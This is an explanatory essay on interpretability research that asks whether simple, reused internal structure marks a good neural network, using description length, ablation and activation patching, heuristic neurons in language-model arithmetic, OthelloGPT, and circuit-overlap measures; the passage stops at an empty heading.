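# Simplicity and reuse as signs of good internal structure in neural networks

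## The claim and the terms it rests on

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm, usually stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes those numbers in small steps until the network's answers to a set of examples are close to the right ones. The remaining error is called the loss. Developers judge the network mostly by its loss and test scores, which don't measure how it reaches its answers. Two networks can give the same answer to every test question even if one uses a long list of special cases and the other uses a single procedure.

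One proposal is that, among networks that perform equally well, researchers should prefer the one whose workings they can explain with fewer special rules and more shared parts. The proposal comes from a worry about ordinary training. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that training tends to break a single concept, such as how to add numbers, into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts, and to tangle together things that should stay separate. They call the result a fractured entangled representation and compare it to spaghetti code, full of "if" statements and copy-pasted logic. Their ideal, a unified factored representation, resembles clean software in which a programmer defines each function once and reuses it. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) share the worry in *Are UFOs Real?* and also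 complain that researchers who study the insides of networks mostly describe the structure they find and seldom evaluate it, because many presume that low loss guarantees good structure.

The proposal makes three independent claims. The claim about value is that shared structure is better. The networks score equally by assumption, so "better" usually means that people can understand and repair such a network more easily and that later training can build on it. Kumar and colleagues imagine a network that uses one part to do arithmetic for calculus and another to do arithmetic for physics. If it learned a more efficient method in calculus, its arithmetic in physics would not improve. The claim about measurement is that someone can assign the structure a number without knowing beforehand which network is the good one. The claim about prediction is that people can use this number to tell how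 the network will behave on inputs unlike its training examples.

Claims about the value of tidy structure, its measurement and its use in prediction are easy to confuse. Tidy structure might be worth having even if nobody can measure it, and a precise measure might predict nothing. A measure might also predict well for reasons that have little to do with structure, for instance because it rises with the length of training. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) gives a general reason for caution: "simplicity is a property of form, while generalisation is of function." Two networks that give the same output for every possible input also behave identically on unfamiliar inputs, even if their internal structures differ. The claim about prediction can therefore only concern networks that agree on the tested inputs but differ on others. The claim about value applies more widely, because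 two networks that behave identically today can still respond differently to further training or repair.

### Inside a network that adds

Suppose a network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 9, which can form 100 pairs, and returns their sum. Like most networks, it is made of layers of simple units. Each unit combines the numbers it gets from the previous layer and passes one number on. A weight is the strength of a connection between two units, and it stays fixed once training ends. An activation is the number a unit puts out for a particular input, so it changes with the input.

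An engineer could build this network in at least three ways. The adder has a single middle unit, with a connection of weight 1 from each input and another of weight 1 to the output. Given 3 and 4, the unit's activation is 7, and so is the output. The table has a hundred detectors, each of which responds to only one pair of numbers and passes on a stored answer. The row network has ten sections, one for each possible first number, and the section for 3 adds 3 to the second number. All three networks get all 100 sums right. They are toy examples, and it would take experiments to find out how trained language models do arithmetic.

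The adder runs a general algorithm, a single procedure that gives the right answer over the whole domain of the task. The sections of the row network are heuristics, internal rules that help on a limited set of inputs. A heuristic is brittle if it fails or misleads outside that set. For example, a rule might answer 9 + 7 by subtracting 1 from 7 and putting a 1 in front of the result, which gives 16. This works whenever the second number is from 1 to 9, but for 9 + 12 it gives 111 instead of 21. Reuse means that one internal part does the same job in several tasks, formats or contexts. The adder would show reuse if it also accepted numbers spelled out as words and sent them through the same middle unit. A second adding unit for words would be the kind of fracture that Kumar and colleagues describe.

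The parts are harder to identify in larger networks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to identify them, look first for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as "the first number is 3". *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, treats features as the fundamental units of representation, which can't be split into simpler factors. A feature often corresponds to a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many units, and seldom to a single unit. A circuit is the subset of a network's parts, with their connections, that carries out a given behaviour. In a network that also subtracts and multiplies, the adding circuit would be the parts and connections that compute sums. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the working assumptions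 that many researchers share: networks hold intermediate variables as features, successive layers combine these in circuits, and the circuits together implement algorithms that people can describe at least to some degree. It also describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative, which is a difficulty for the claim about measurement regardless of the measure chosen.

Two interventions test whether a part does what a researcher thinks it does. Ablation removes or neutralizes the part to see what the network loses. Ablating the table's detector for 3 + 4 makes one answer wrong, ablating the row network's section for 3 makes ten wrong, and ablating the adder's middle unit makes every answer wrong except the one for 0 + 0. Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input. For example, a researcher can run the adder on 3 + 4, which sets the middle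 unit to 7, then run it on 2 + 6 and force the unit to 7. If the answer changes from 8 to 7, the unit carries the sum.

Both interventions assume that someone has chosen the right parts, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that the obvious candidates, such as single units, often have no clear-cut role. One response is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. For 3 + 4, a researcher would hope to see entries such as "the first number is 3" and "the sum is 7" instead of several hundred unlabelled numbers.

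### A hundred sums in bits

Counting rules by eye does not get far, because nothing settles what counts as one rule. Description length replaces the count with the number of bits that it takes to state something exactly in an agreed code. The idea behind it, as Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains, is that any regularity in data allows a description with fewer symbols than a literal copy. The minimum description length (MDL) principle therefore recommends, for data D, the hypothesis H with the smallest total

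L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D | H) the length of the data once the hypothesis is known. A description with these two components is a two-part code.

Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explain the principle as a problem of sending a message. A sender and a receiver have the same table, except that the receiver's copy lacks the last column. The sender wants to supply that column in as few bits as possible. She can send it entry by entry, or she can send a rule and then list the exceptions.

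In the sums example, both parties have the 100 pairs, and the receiver lacks the answers. Each answer is one of 19 values (0 to 18), so a plain list takes 100 × log₂ 19, or about 425 bits. Suppose the agreed code uses 40 bits for "add the two numbers" and 25 bits for each row rule of the form "if the first number is 3, add 3 to the second"; these lengths are only illustrative. Following Quinlan and Rivest's scheme, the sender then states how many of the 100 answers break the rule, which takes log₂ 101, or 6.7 bits, even if none do. Identifying which k answers break it takes log₂ of the number of ways to pick k items from 100, and giving the correct answer for each takes log₂ 18, or 4.2 bits. Three exceptions therefore add 6.7 + 17.3 + 12.5, or about 36 bits.

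| What the sender transmits | Rules | Answers or exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain list of answers | 0 | 425 | 425 |
| Ten row rules, no exceptions | 250 | 7 | 257 |
| The addition rule, no exceptions | 40 | 7 | 47 |
| The addition rule, three exceptions | 40 | 36 | 76 |

The rule still saves bits when three of the 100 answers are exceptions. The saving shrinks as the number of exceptions grows, and disappears when 71 answers break the rule. When the data has little regularity, the scheme can take more bits than listing the entries directly. In Quinlan and Rivest's example, a column of 14 yes-or-no entries has nine positives, and marking the positives this way takes 14.9 bits instead of 14.

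The figure of 40 bits is questionable because it depends on the choice of code. A code with a single symbol for addition would use fewer bits, and a code that had to build addition out of counting would use more. Grünwald identifies this dependence as the weak point of the simple two-part code. A theoretical remedy is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Changing from one general-purpose programming language to another alters that length by at most a constant, which does not grow with the data. But no program can find the shortest program in every case, and for something as small as 100 sums the constant may outweigh all the other terms. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, write the length of a hypothesis as −log₂ of the probability that the code assigns to it in advance, so a 40-bit rule has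 a prior probability of about one in a trillion. They note that the choice of those probabilities over a neural network's weights is also potentially arbitrary.

The column the sender transmits holds the correct sums if the goal is to learn arithmetic, and the network's own answers, including its mistakes, if the goal is to explain a network. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network itself does, so an explanation that leaves out three mistakes to save 29 bits is less faithful. But even a perfect account of the answers doesn't describe how the network produces them. The adder, the table and the row network give identical answers, so the shortest message about those answers is the same 47 bits for all three. To tell them apart, the message has to cover their internal activity. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, do this with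 sparse autoencoders. The sender transmits the dictionary entries active for each input, together with the decoder that turns them back into approximate activations.

### Simple function, simple weights, simple explanation

"Simple" can describe a network's input-output function, its trained weights or a researcher's explanation of it. Arguments about internal structure often go wrong by switching from one of these meanings to another.

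The function is the mapping from questions to answers, regardless of what produces it. One can measure its complexity from the outputs alone. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) does this for functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs by writing the outputs in a fixed order as a string and estimating the string's complexity. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, instead follow the output along straight paths between data points and measure the degree of polynomial needed to fit the curve. The two approaches can disagree. Addition gives a straight line along every such path. A function that returns only the last digit of the sum drops from 9 to 0 partway along some paths, so it needs a polynomial of higher degree, although it takes hardly longer to describe in words.

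Many settings of a network's weights can produce the same function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) calls the mapping from weights to functions the parameter-function map, and notes that a short procedure can compute it by reading in the parameters, filling in the network and evaluating it on every input. So if the weights have a short description, the function has one that is not much longer. But a function with a short description can come from weights that have no short description. For example, suppose a thousand random connections are added to a network that does addition, all leading into a unit whose outgoing weight is zero. The network still does addition, but its full list of weights no longer has a short description.

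How simple the weights are also depends on how one counts. The adder has three weights and the table has hundreds, so the table is much more complex by parameter count. But its stored answers follow a pattern that a few lines of code could generate, so its weights also have a short description under a clever enough encoding. Shaw and colleagues make the general point that a network's true complexity can be far smaller than its parameter count. Measures based on the size of the weights have a different weakness. Changing the adder's incoming weights to 10 and its outgoing weight to 0.1 leaves every answer the same but raises the sum of the squared weights from 3 to about 200. Zhang and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the function, because rewriting the parameters without changing the function cannot change the score.

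Someone's explanation of a network is a third object. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, list three ways to measure its simplicity: the number of entities it posits, its description length, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They concede that the number of entities is ambiguous. The table, for example, can be counted as one lookup table or as a hundred entries. They also warn that an explanation may seem plausible and still not correspond to anything in the network. "It adds the two numbers with one shared part" is a short, attractive explanation of the table that predicts every answer but gets the mechanism wrong, as ablating one detector would show.

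A researcher can also make the opposite error, writing a very long explanation of a simple network by describing it unit by unit when its features lie in directions across many units. An essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, compares a network's parameters to a compiled computer program, finite and in principle intelligible, and warns against expecting a short explanation. *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes "re-writing simplicity", the length of a network's algorithm in some other language, from "parameter simplicity", the amount of its own parameters that the network uses to encode that algorithm. A researcher's explanation is an attempt at such a rewriting. If the explanation is faithful, its length gives only an upper limit on how much there was to explain.

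### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Suppose the network trains on 80 of the 100 pairs, picked at random, and is then tested on the other 20. This is in-distribution testing, because the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs. A table fails because it has no detector for a pair that wasn't in its training data. The row network passes because each of its sections trained on about eight of its ten pairs, and the rule it applies covers the rest. The adder also passes, so the test can't distinguish it from the row network.

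Out-of-distribution (OOD) testing uses inputs from a different source than the training data, here numbers above 9. Given 12 + 3, the adder returns 15, but the row network has no section to use. Given 3 + 12, the row network answers correctly. A network can therefore pass one OOD test and fail another that looks almost the same, so a report that it "generalizes" means little without an account of how the test inputs differ from the training inputs.

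The standard argument for short descriptions concerns the first kind of test. Grünwald warns that an overly complex curve will fit new points badly, but he means new points from the same source as the old ones. An argument that shorter descriptions do better on the 20 held-out sums doesn't directly apply to 12 + 3, so the claim about prediction needs further support.

Knowing that a network uses a single shared rule also does not settle what it will do outside the training range. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, consider the function y = |x| on the interval from −1 to 1, where it matches one stretch of a repeating triangle wave, so either pattern would unify the data. Similarly, a network might add two numbers and then wrap around at 19, as a clock does at 12, so that 12 + 9 gives 2. This rule would fit all of the original 100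 pairs, because no two digits add up to more than 18. The network would show coherence, which means that its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs follows one consistent rule, whether or not that rule is the intended one.

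## Brittle heuristics and general algorithms

A full description of a heuristic includes which inputs activate it, how it affects the answer to them, and what it does on all other inputs. The row network's section for 3 does nothing when the first number is not 3, whereas the shortcut for 9 + 7 stays active beyond its range and gets 9 + 12 wrong. The range of an entry in a memorized table is a single input. The range of a general algorithm is the whole domain, so inputs can fall outside it only if someone enlarges the domain.

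A definition of a heuristic that leaves out behaviour on inputs outside the training data cannot separate brittle heuristics from general algorithms. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a forum post, defines a heuristic as "a local, interpretable, and simple function" that a network learns from its training data, and gives arithmetic functions as one example. By that definition, the adder's middle unit is probably a heuristic too, although it works for every pair of numbers.

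### Testing a rule outside its range

Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A network can score well on it by checking whether the two sentences share most of their words. This rule fails on pairs such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor", where the words are the same but the second sentence does not follow from the first. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) test networks on such pairs from the HANS dataset. A network that relied on overlap alone would get all of these pairs wrong.

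A low score on such pairs indicates that the network has a brittle rule somewhere. To find out whether a part is responsible, a researcher can ablate it and repeat the test. If accuracy rises, the part was pushing the network towards wrong answers. If accuracy stays the same, either the part was inactive on these inputs or other parts made up for its loss. If accuracy falls, the part is useful on a wider range of inputs than the researcher supposed.

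A rule that fails this test may still be useful. Asami and Sugawara (2024), in *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?*, argue that it is too hasty to treat every heuristic in a language model as a flaw, because people also use fallible shortcuts. They had 304 English speakers read sentences, some of them odd ("The ball kicked the boy"), and answer a yes-or-no question about each. When the right answer was no, accuracy fell from 86.9% for sentences with one statement to 67.3% for sentences with three, but it stayed above 94% when the right answer was yes. They think readers with a lot to remember keep the words but lose the detailed grammar, and so tend to say yes when the question and sentence share words. This shortcut saves effort and works for most everyday sentences.

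### Arithmetic in four language models

A language model is a network that predicts the next token, a word or other short piece of text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether such models do arithmetic with a general algorithm or from memory. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, all released between 2021 and 2024. The prompts had the form "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300, and the model had to give the answer as the next token, without intermediate working. Llama3-8B got 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right, while GPT-J got 23% of additions and 9% of subtractions right.

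All four models are transformers, which have two main kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately, and their individual units are called neurons. To find the components that matter, Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching. They patched one head or MLP at a time, for example from a run on "21 + 17 =" (answer 38) into a run on "226 − 68 =" (answer 158). They measured the effect as

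½ [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ],

where P is a probability before the patch and P\* the same probability after it. The value is high if the patch makes 38 more likely or 158 less likely.

In Llama3-8B, this method revealed a simple route. The first MLP adds information about each number separately. For example, one of its neurons is active for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. A few attention heads then copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position. From layer 16 of 32 onwards, the MLPs at that position raise the logit of the right answer, the score that the model turns into a probability. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20.

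To check the circuit's faithfulness, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average activations. If S is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token, faithfulness is

(S with the circuit only − S with everything averaged) / (S of the full model − S with everything averaged).

It averaged 0.96 across the four operations. The test used only prompts that the full model answers correctly, so this figure measures only how well the circuit reproduces the model's correct answers.

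Nikankin and colleagues then patched single neurons. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness, which makes 3,200 neurons over 16 layers for each operation. Many of these neurons had a recognizable pattern. For example, neuron 12439 in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. The researchers defined five types of rule by hand:

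- a number (one of the operands or the result) lies in a certain range;
- a number leaves a certain remainder when divided by, say, 3 or 8;
- a number has certain digits in certain places;
- the two operands are equal;
- for division only, the result is one of a few unrelated values.

They matched a neuron to a rule when at least 60% of the prompts the rule covers were also among those that activated the neuron most strongly. They classified 91% of the 3,200 neurons this way.

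No single rule of this kind determines that 226 − 68 is 158. As a simplification, suppose that three rules each add one point to every number that fits them. The range rule is the neuron just described, and the two digit rules are illustrative.

| Rule about the result | 158 | 168 | 157 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Last digit is 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
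| Total | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The right answer scores one point higher than the next best. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, each by a different small amount. Nikankin and colleagues call the result a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between an algorithm and memorization.

Two ablation experiments support the claim that these rules produce the answers. In one, the researchers removed all the neurons of one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on prompts that fit the heuristic fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, more than on prompts that did not fit it. They say it fell no further because neurons often miss some of the prompts they should respond to, and because other heuristics still support the right answer. In the other experiment, they identified the heuristics that should apply to a particular prompt and removed the neurons that best matched those heuristics. This reduced accuracy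 far more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that should not apply.

The ablations are better evidence than the 91% figure, because each neuron had many chances to match a rule. The remainder rules alone allow 83 conditions on each operand and 83 on the result. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for patterns that people find natural, and that models that split numbers into single digits might work differently.

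Llama3-8B had more matching neurons, on average, for 50 sums it got wrong than for 50 it got right, so a shortage of rules did not cause the errors. However, the matching neurons contributed slightly less to the right answer's logit when the model got the sum wrong. All of these errors occurred within the tested range of 0 to 300. The experiments therefore show that the rules are narrow and imperfect, but not whether they push the model toward wrong answers on larger numbers or stop contributing.

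The researchers also looked at saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from 23,000 to 143,000 training steps, to see whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each stage, the neurons that would survive to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution, and removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The analysis found no rival mechanism, but it could not cover the first 23,000 steps, when the model was still poor at arithmetic.

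### Waves, a helix and the same neurons

A neuron that is active when the result lies between 150 and 180 must depend on both operands, because neither 226 nor 68 alone determines whether the result is in that range. Some earlier step must therefore combine the two numbers. Research on how models represent numbers suggests that this step is more regular than a set of unrelated rules.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2-XL extra training on sums of numbers up to 260, after which it answered 99.74% of held-out questions correctly. They found that its outputs combine waves over the number line. For 15 + 93, a slow wave favours numbers near 108, while faster waves favour numbers with the right remainder, such as even numbers or numbers that end in 8. The five strongest waves were enough to single out 108.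 When trained from scratch, the same network used only slow waves and was less accurate, but it reached perfect test accuracy once the researchers gave it the number representations of a pre-trained model.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B without further training. They describe the models' representation of a number a with nine values: a itself and the pair cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. These values trace a generalized helix, a line combined with several circles. On the circle of period 10, the number 15 is half a turn from zero and 93 is three tenths of a turn from zero. Adding the angles gives eight tenths of a turn, the position of every number ending in 8, including the sum, 108. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining angles in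 this way, a method other researchers had found in small networks trained on modular addition.

The evidence is also causal. Patching GPT-J's own activation for a number into a run with a different number raised the logit of the right answer by up to 8.34. Patching in the helix version of that activation raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a general-purpose statistical summary (principal component analysis). GPT-J's MLPs 14 to 18 seem to build a helix for the sum, which MLPs 19 to 27 then turn into an answer.

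The helix and the bag of heuristics largely describe the same thing at different levels. A neuron that is active for results ending in 8 responds to one position on the circle of period 10, and a range neuron can use the line and the slowest circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled GPT-J's most important neurons as combinations of these components, and the modelled neurons achieved about 75% of the real neurons' performance. Much of the apparent variety among the heuristics may therefore come from a few shared coordinates.

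The two accounts still differ on whether the model first computes a sum that later neurons use. Kantamneni and Tegmark say it does. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of independent rules, and regard the Fourier features as only part of a more complex mechanism. The evidence does not settle the dispute. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum, so that step might itself consist of many partial rules. They also found that the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of their models, and they allow that angle addition may be one method among several.

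The comparison is harder because the experiments differed. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers from 0 to 99 and added instructions to the prompts, and GPT-J got 80.5% of its sums right, compared with 23% in the experiments of Nikankin and colleagues. GPT-J's representation of numbers also changes abruptly at 100. The helix is therefore regular but not general. It fits addition of small numbers well, but it captured less than the statistical summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

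Later work still uses the term "heuristics". *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) reports that each of three Llama-3 models uses many of the same heuristic neurons whether arithmetic is presented as symbols, word problems or code.

### A thousand patterns for Othello

Othello has a fixed board and a finite list of legal situations, so it suits heuristics better than arithmetic does. A move is legal if it traps a straight or diagonal line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and one of the player's own. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. It was never shown the board, but researchers can read the state of each square from its activations.

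*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report on the forum LessWrong, examines how OthelloGPT works out the board and the legal moves. In layers 4 to 6 alone, neurons that each support a single move detected 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns of pieces that make some move legal almost perfectly, and 90.6% under a looser standard. The report also describes a rule that sometimes goes wrong. When a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the network marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. If one of the occupied squares belongs to the current player, later layers have to correct the mistake.

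Ablation gave weaker support. Removing a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the move's probability by only 1.5% on average, which could mean that other neurons cover the same pattern or that the neuron matters little. The report presents the bag of heuristics as a best guess and does not rule out that the network also uses a succinct algorithm.

Networks that play games can also learn something closer to a procedure. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the chess network Leela represents future optimal moves, and that in certain positions its choice of move depends on these representations. Since this holds only in certain positions, the same network may well use simpler rules too.

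### General behaviour built on heuristics

Removing a network's heuristics may not make it generalize better. Bhaskar and colleagues tested a related idea, that a network contains separate subnetworks for the brittle and general solutions, one of which eventually determines its behavior. They trained BERT, an older language model, on natural language inference, then searched for subsets of its attention heads that preserved its performance. They repeated the search with 12 random seeds.

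With half of the heads and MLP layers removed, the subnetworks stayed within about 3 points of the full model on ordinary test pairs, but they differed widely on HANS, with accuracy ranging from 4.1% to 50.2% on one kind of sentence, such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran". With 70% removed, they still got 74 to 76% of ordinary pairs right but failed almost completely on HANS. Bhaskar and colleagues found that every subnetwork, including those that did not generalize at all, contained the same nine heads, so the subnetworks were not separate. They call these heads the heuristic core. Four of them link words that occur in both sentences.

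Ablating the core heads one at a time from the full model gave very different results. Without head 0 in layer 4, accuracy on pairs with swapped subject and object fell from 86.7% to 45.4%, and without three of the early heads it fell to 3.6%, although accuracy on ordinary pairs dropped by only about 3 points. The general behaviour apparently depends on detecting which words overlap before checking their order. Removing head 10 in layer 10, by contrast, raised accuracy on the "if" sentences from 33.0% to 41.1%, as expected of a head that contributes to errors there.

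The number of components needed to reproduce the model's behavior on HANS also rose as the model learned to generalize, because new heads used the output of the old ones. The researchers found similar results in RoBERTa and, with some differences, in GPT-2. They caution that much larger models may behave differently. Even so, their results are evidence against equating fewer components with better generalization.

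### Hard cases for the distinction

The ten sections of the row network are narrow rules, but together they cover all 100 sums. They cannot fail within that domain, so testing the answers there would reveal no weakness. The same is true of a network with a correct detector for each of Othello's 1,036 patterns, since the board never grows. Nikankin and colleagues say that heuristics can suffice for legal moves in a board game, while no heuristic is likely to cover every possible sum. A complete set of rules is therefore brittle only if someone will use the network outside the domain that the rules cover.

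Such a bag of heuristics may even be an algorithm in a form that is hard to recognize. A commenter on the OthelloGPT report points out that a program with loops looks like many unrelated local checks once it runs on parallel hardware. An eight-layer network cannot update the board move by move through a game of up to 60 moves, so it has to do much of the work in parallel. The commenter suggests asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. The definition of a legal move in Othello does generate all 1,036 patterns, but the network might still have learned each pattern separately and got some of them wrong.

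An exact rule that covers few cases poses a different problem. "If the two numbers are equal, their difference is 0" is always correct, but it doesn't apply to 226 − 68. This does no harm if the rule is inactive when the numbers differ and another part of the network handles those cases. When a narrow rule is brittle, the cause is often the condition that activates it. For example, a neuron that only approximates the equality rule might stay active for 226 − 225 and increase the logit of 0, although the answer is 1.

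When many weak rules are combined, the accuracy of each one is a poor guide to the accuracy of the whole. A majority vote of 101 rules that are each right on 60% of inputs is right about 98% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 60% of the time if they all err on the same inputs. OthelloGPT seems to benefit from errors that cancel, because its top prediction is an illegal move in only about 0.01% of cases. But errors that are independent on familiar inputs can coincide on unfamiliar ones, for example if all the rules rely on a representation of numbers that changes at 100. A test for brittleness therefore has to cover the rules in combination as well as individually.

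### When the number of heuristics means something

The heuristics in Llama3-8B's arithmetic circuit for one operation can be counted as five types of rule, hundreds of specific conditions, or 3,200 neurons, but none of these is the true number. Some conditions are equivalent, such as "the last digit is 8" and "the remainder after division by 10 is 8", so Nikankin and colleagues left out remainders after division by 10. Others depend on where the researchers placed the boundaries, so a neuron that is active from 105 to 205 is recorded as a rule for 100 to 200. One neuron can also match several rules.

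Counting rules is meaningful when the unit is fixed in advance and the networks being compared do the same task equally well. One such unit is a part that can be ablated without breaking the others. By that standard, the table has a hundred rules, the row network has ten and the adder has one, regardless of how anyone describes them. The same count matters for repair, because an engineer who wanted to change how the row network adds would have to make the change in ten places.

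The length of an explanation depends on how we divide up the rules. The ten row rules all have the form "if the first number is k, add k to the second", so a single line, the rule for addition, can state them all. This gives one rule if we count lines and ten if we count breakable parts.

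## Reuse of features and circuits

Counting the breakable parts of a network doesn't show how many contexts each part serves. A network that adds numbers written as digits, as words and in program code could have three separate adders or one shared adder. Only the shared adder would be reuse, because the same part would do the addition in all three formats.

Reuse is a stronger claim than overlap because the shared part must do the same job in both circuits. Two circuits overlap if they share a part, which a researcher can establish by ablating the part in each setting. But the same unit might carry the sum when the network adds and the month when it reads a date. Activation patching can test whether the job is the same. If copying the unit's activation from "3 + 4" into a run on "two plus six" changes the answer from eight to seven, the unit carries the sum in both formats.

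How much reuse is found also depends on what counts as a part. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, point out that units can simply carry values that the weights compute, so two tasks can share a unit and still compute its value separately. Similarly, *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that in language models that grade text, the circuits for every pair of tasks shared more components than connections.

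### Overlap and its chance level

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, or intersection over union. For two sets of important parts A and B, it is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of parts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It equals 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common.

Unrelated circuits share some parts by chance. If each contains a random fraction p of a network's n parts, they have about p²n parts in common and about (2p − p²)n in total, so the index (shared parts divided by total parts) is about p / (2 − p). In a network with 10,000 neurons, for example, two random sets of 100 (p = 1%) would typically share one neuron out of 199 in total, which gives an index of about 0.005. The chance level rises with the size of the sets, to 0.05 at 10% and 0.18 at 30%, so an overlap figure means little unless the sizes are known.

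The index is also limited when the two sets differ in size. In a network that Csordás and colleagues trained to add and multiply, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. The index could not have exceeded 1 / 3.8, or 0.26, even if multiplication had used every addition weight. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divide the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller set, which gives 1 whenever one set contains the other.

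Overlap far above chance can still be uninformative. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits from five language models for six tasks, from addition to school science questions. They treated each attention head and each whole MLP as one part and kept the most important 10% of parts for each example. Circuits for different tasks had an average overlap index of 0.56, about ten times the chance level. Yet ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs, which seem to matter for nearly everything the models do. When Li and Subramani estimated importance with a second method, the new circuit for a task had an overlap index of only 0.23 with the original circuit for that task.

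### Running one task's circuit on another

Cross-task faithfulness measures what a circuit can do instead of which parts it contains. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, define it with pairs of prompts. To test the circuit of task B on task A, they run the model on a clean prompt from task A, such as "2 * 12 + 3", whose answer is 27. They leave the connections in B's circuit alone. On all other connections, they replace the activations with those from a corrupted prompt, such as "13 − 4 + 9", whose answer is 18. If m is the logit of 27 minus the logit of 18, the score for this pair is

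(m with B's circuit only − m on the corrupted prompt) / (m on the clean prompt − m on the corrupted prompt).

For example, if m is 6 on the clean prompt, −6 on the corrupted prompt and 3 with only B's circuit, the score is 9/12, or 0.75. The faithfulness of B's circuit on task A is the average score over all pairs, which can fall below 0 or exceed 1.

Unlike the Jaccard index, this measure has a direction. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) gives an example from protein language models, which process sequences of amino acids. The two measures agree in this case. The circuits for completing exact and approximate repeats overlapped heavily, and the circuit for approximate repeats scored above 1 on exact ones. The paper attributes this to a common core that both tasks use, with further steps for approximate repeats.

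### The same addition learned twice

Csordás and colleagues designed a task in which reuse would have been easy to recognize. They trained small networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each. The sums had separate inputs and outputs but used the same operation and range of numbers. After training, they froze the weights and searched for a mask that removed as many weights as possible without harming the network's ability to compute the first sum.

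With only the remaining weights, the networks got 100% of the first sums right and 1% of the second, the same as random guessing. The researchers then removed only the weights that the first sum needed. A feedforward network, which passes its input through the layers once, still got 94% of the second sums right. An LSTM, which works in repeated steps and could have used one adder twice, got 100%. The networks had learned the same addition twice, the kind of fracture that Kumar and colleagues worry about.

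Addition and multiplication, by contrast, shared many weights in the first and last layers when they used the same inputs and outputs. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. They suggest that learning to send a number to an existing adder is hard because the same weights must both route and transform the number. If so, transformers may share more than these small networks did, because a transformer's components all read from and write to a common channel.

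### Names and colours in GPT-2 Medium

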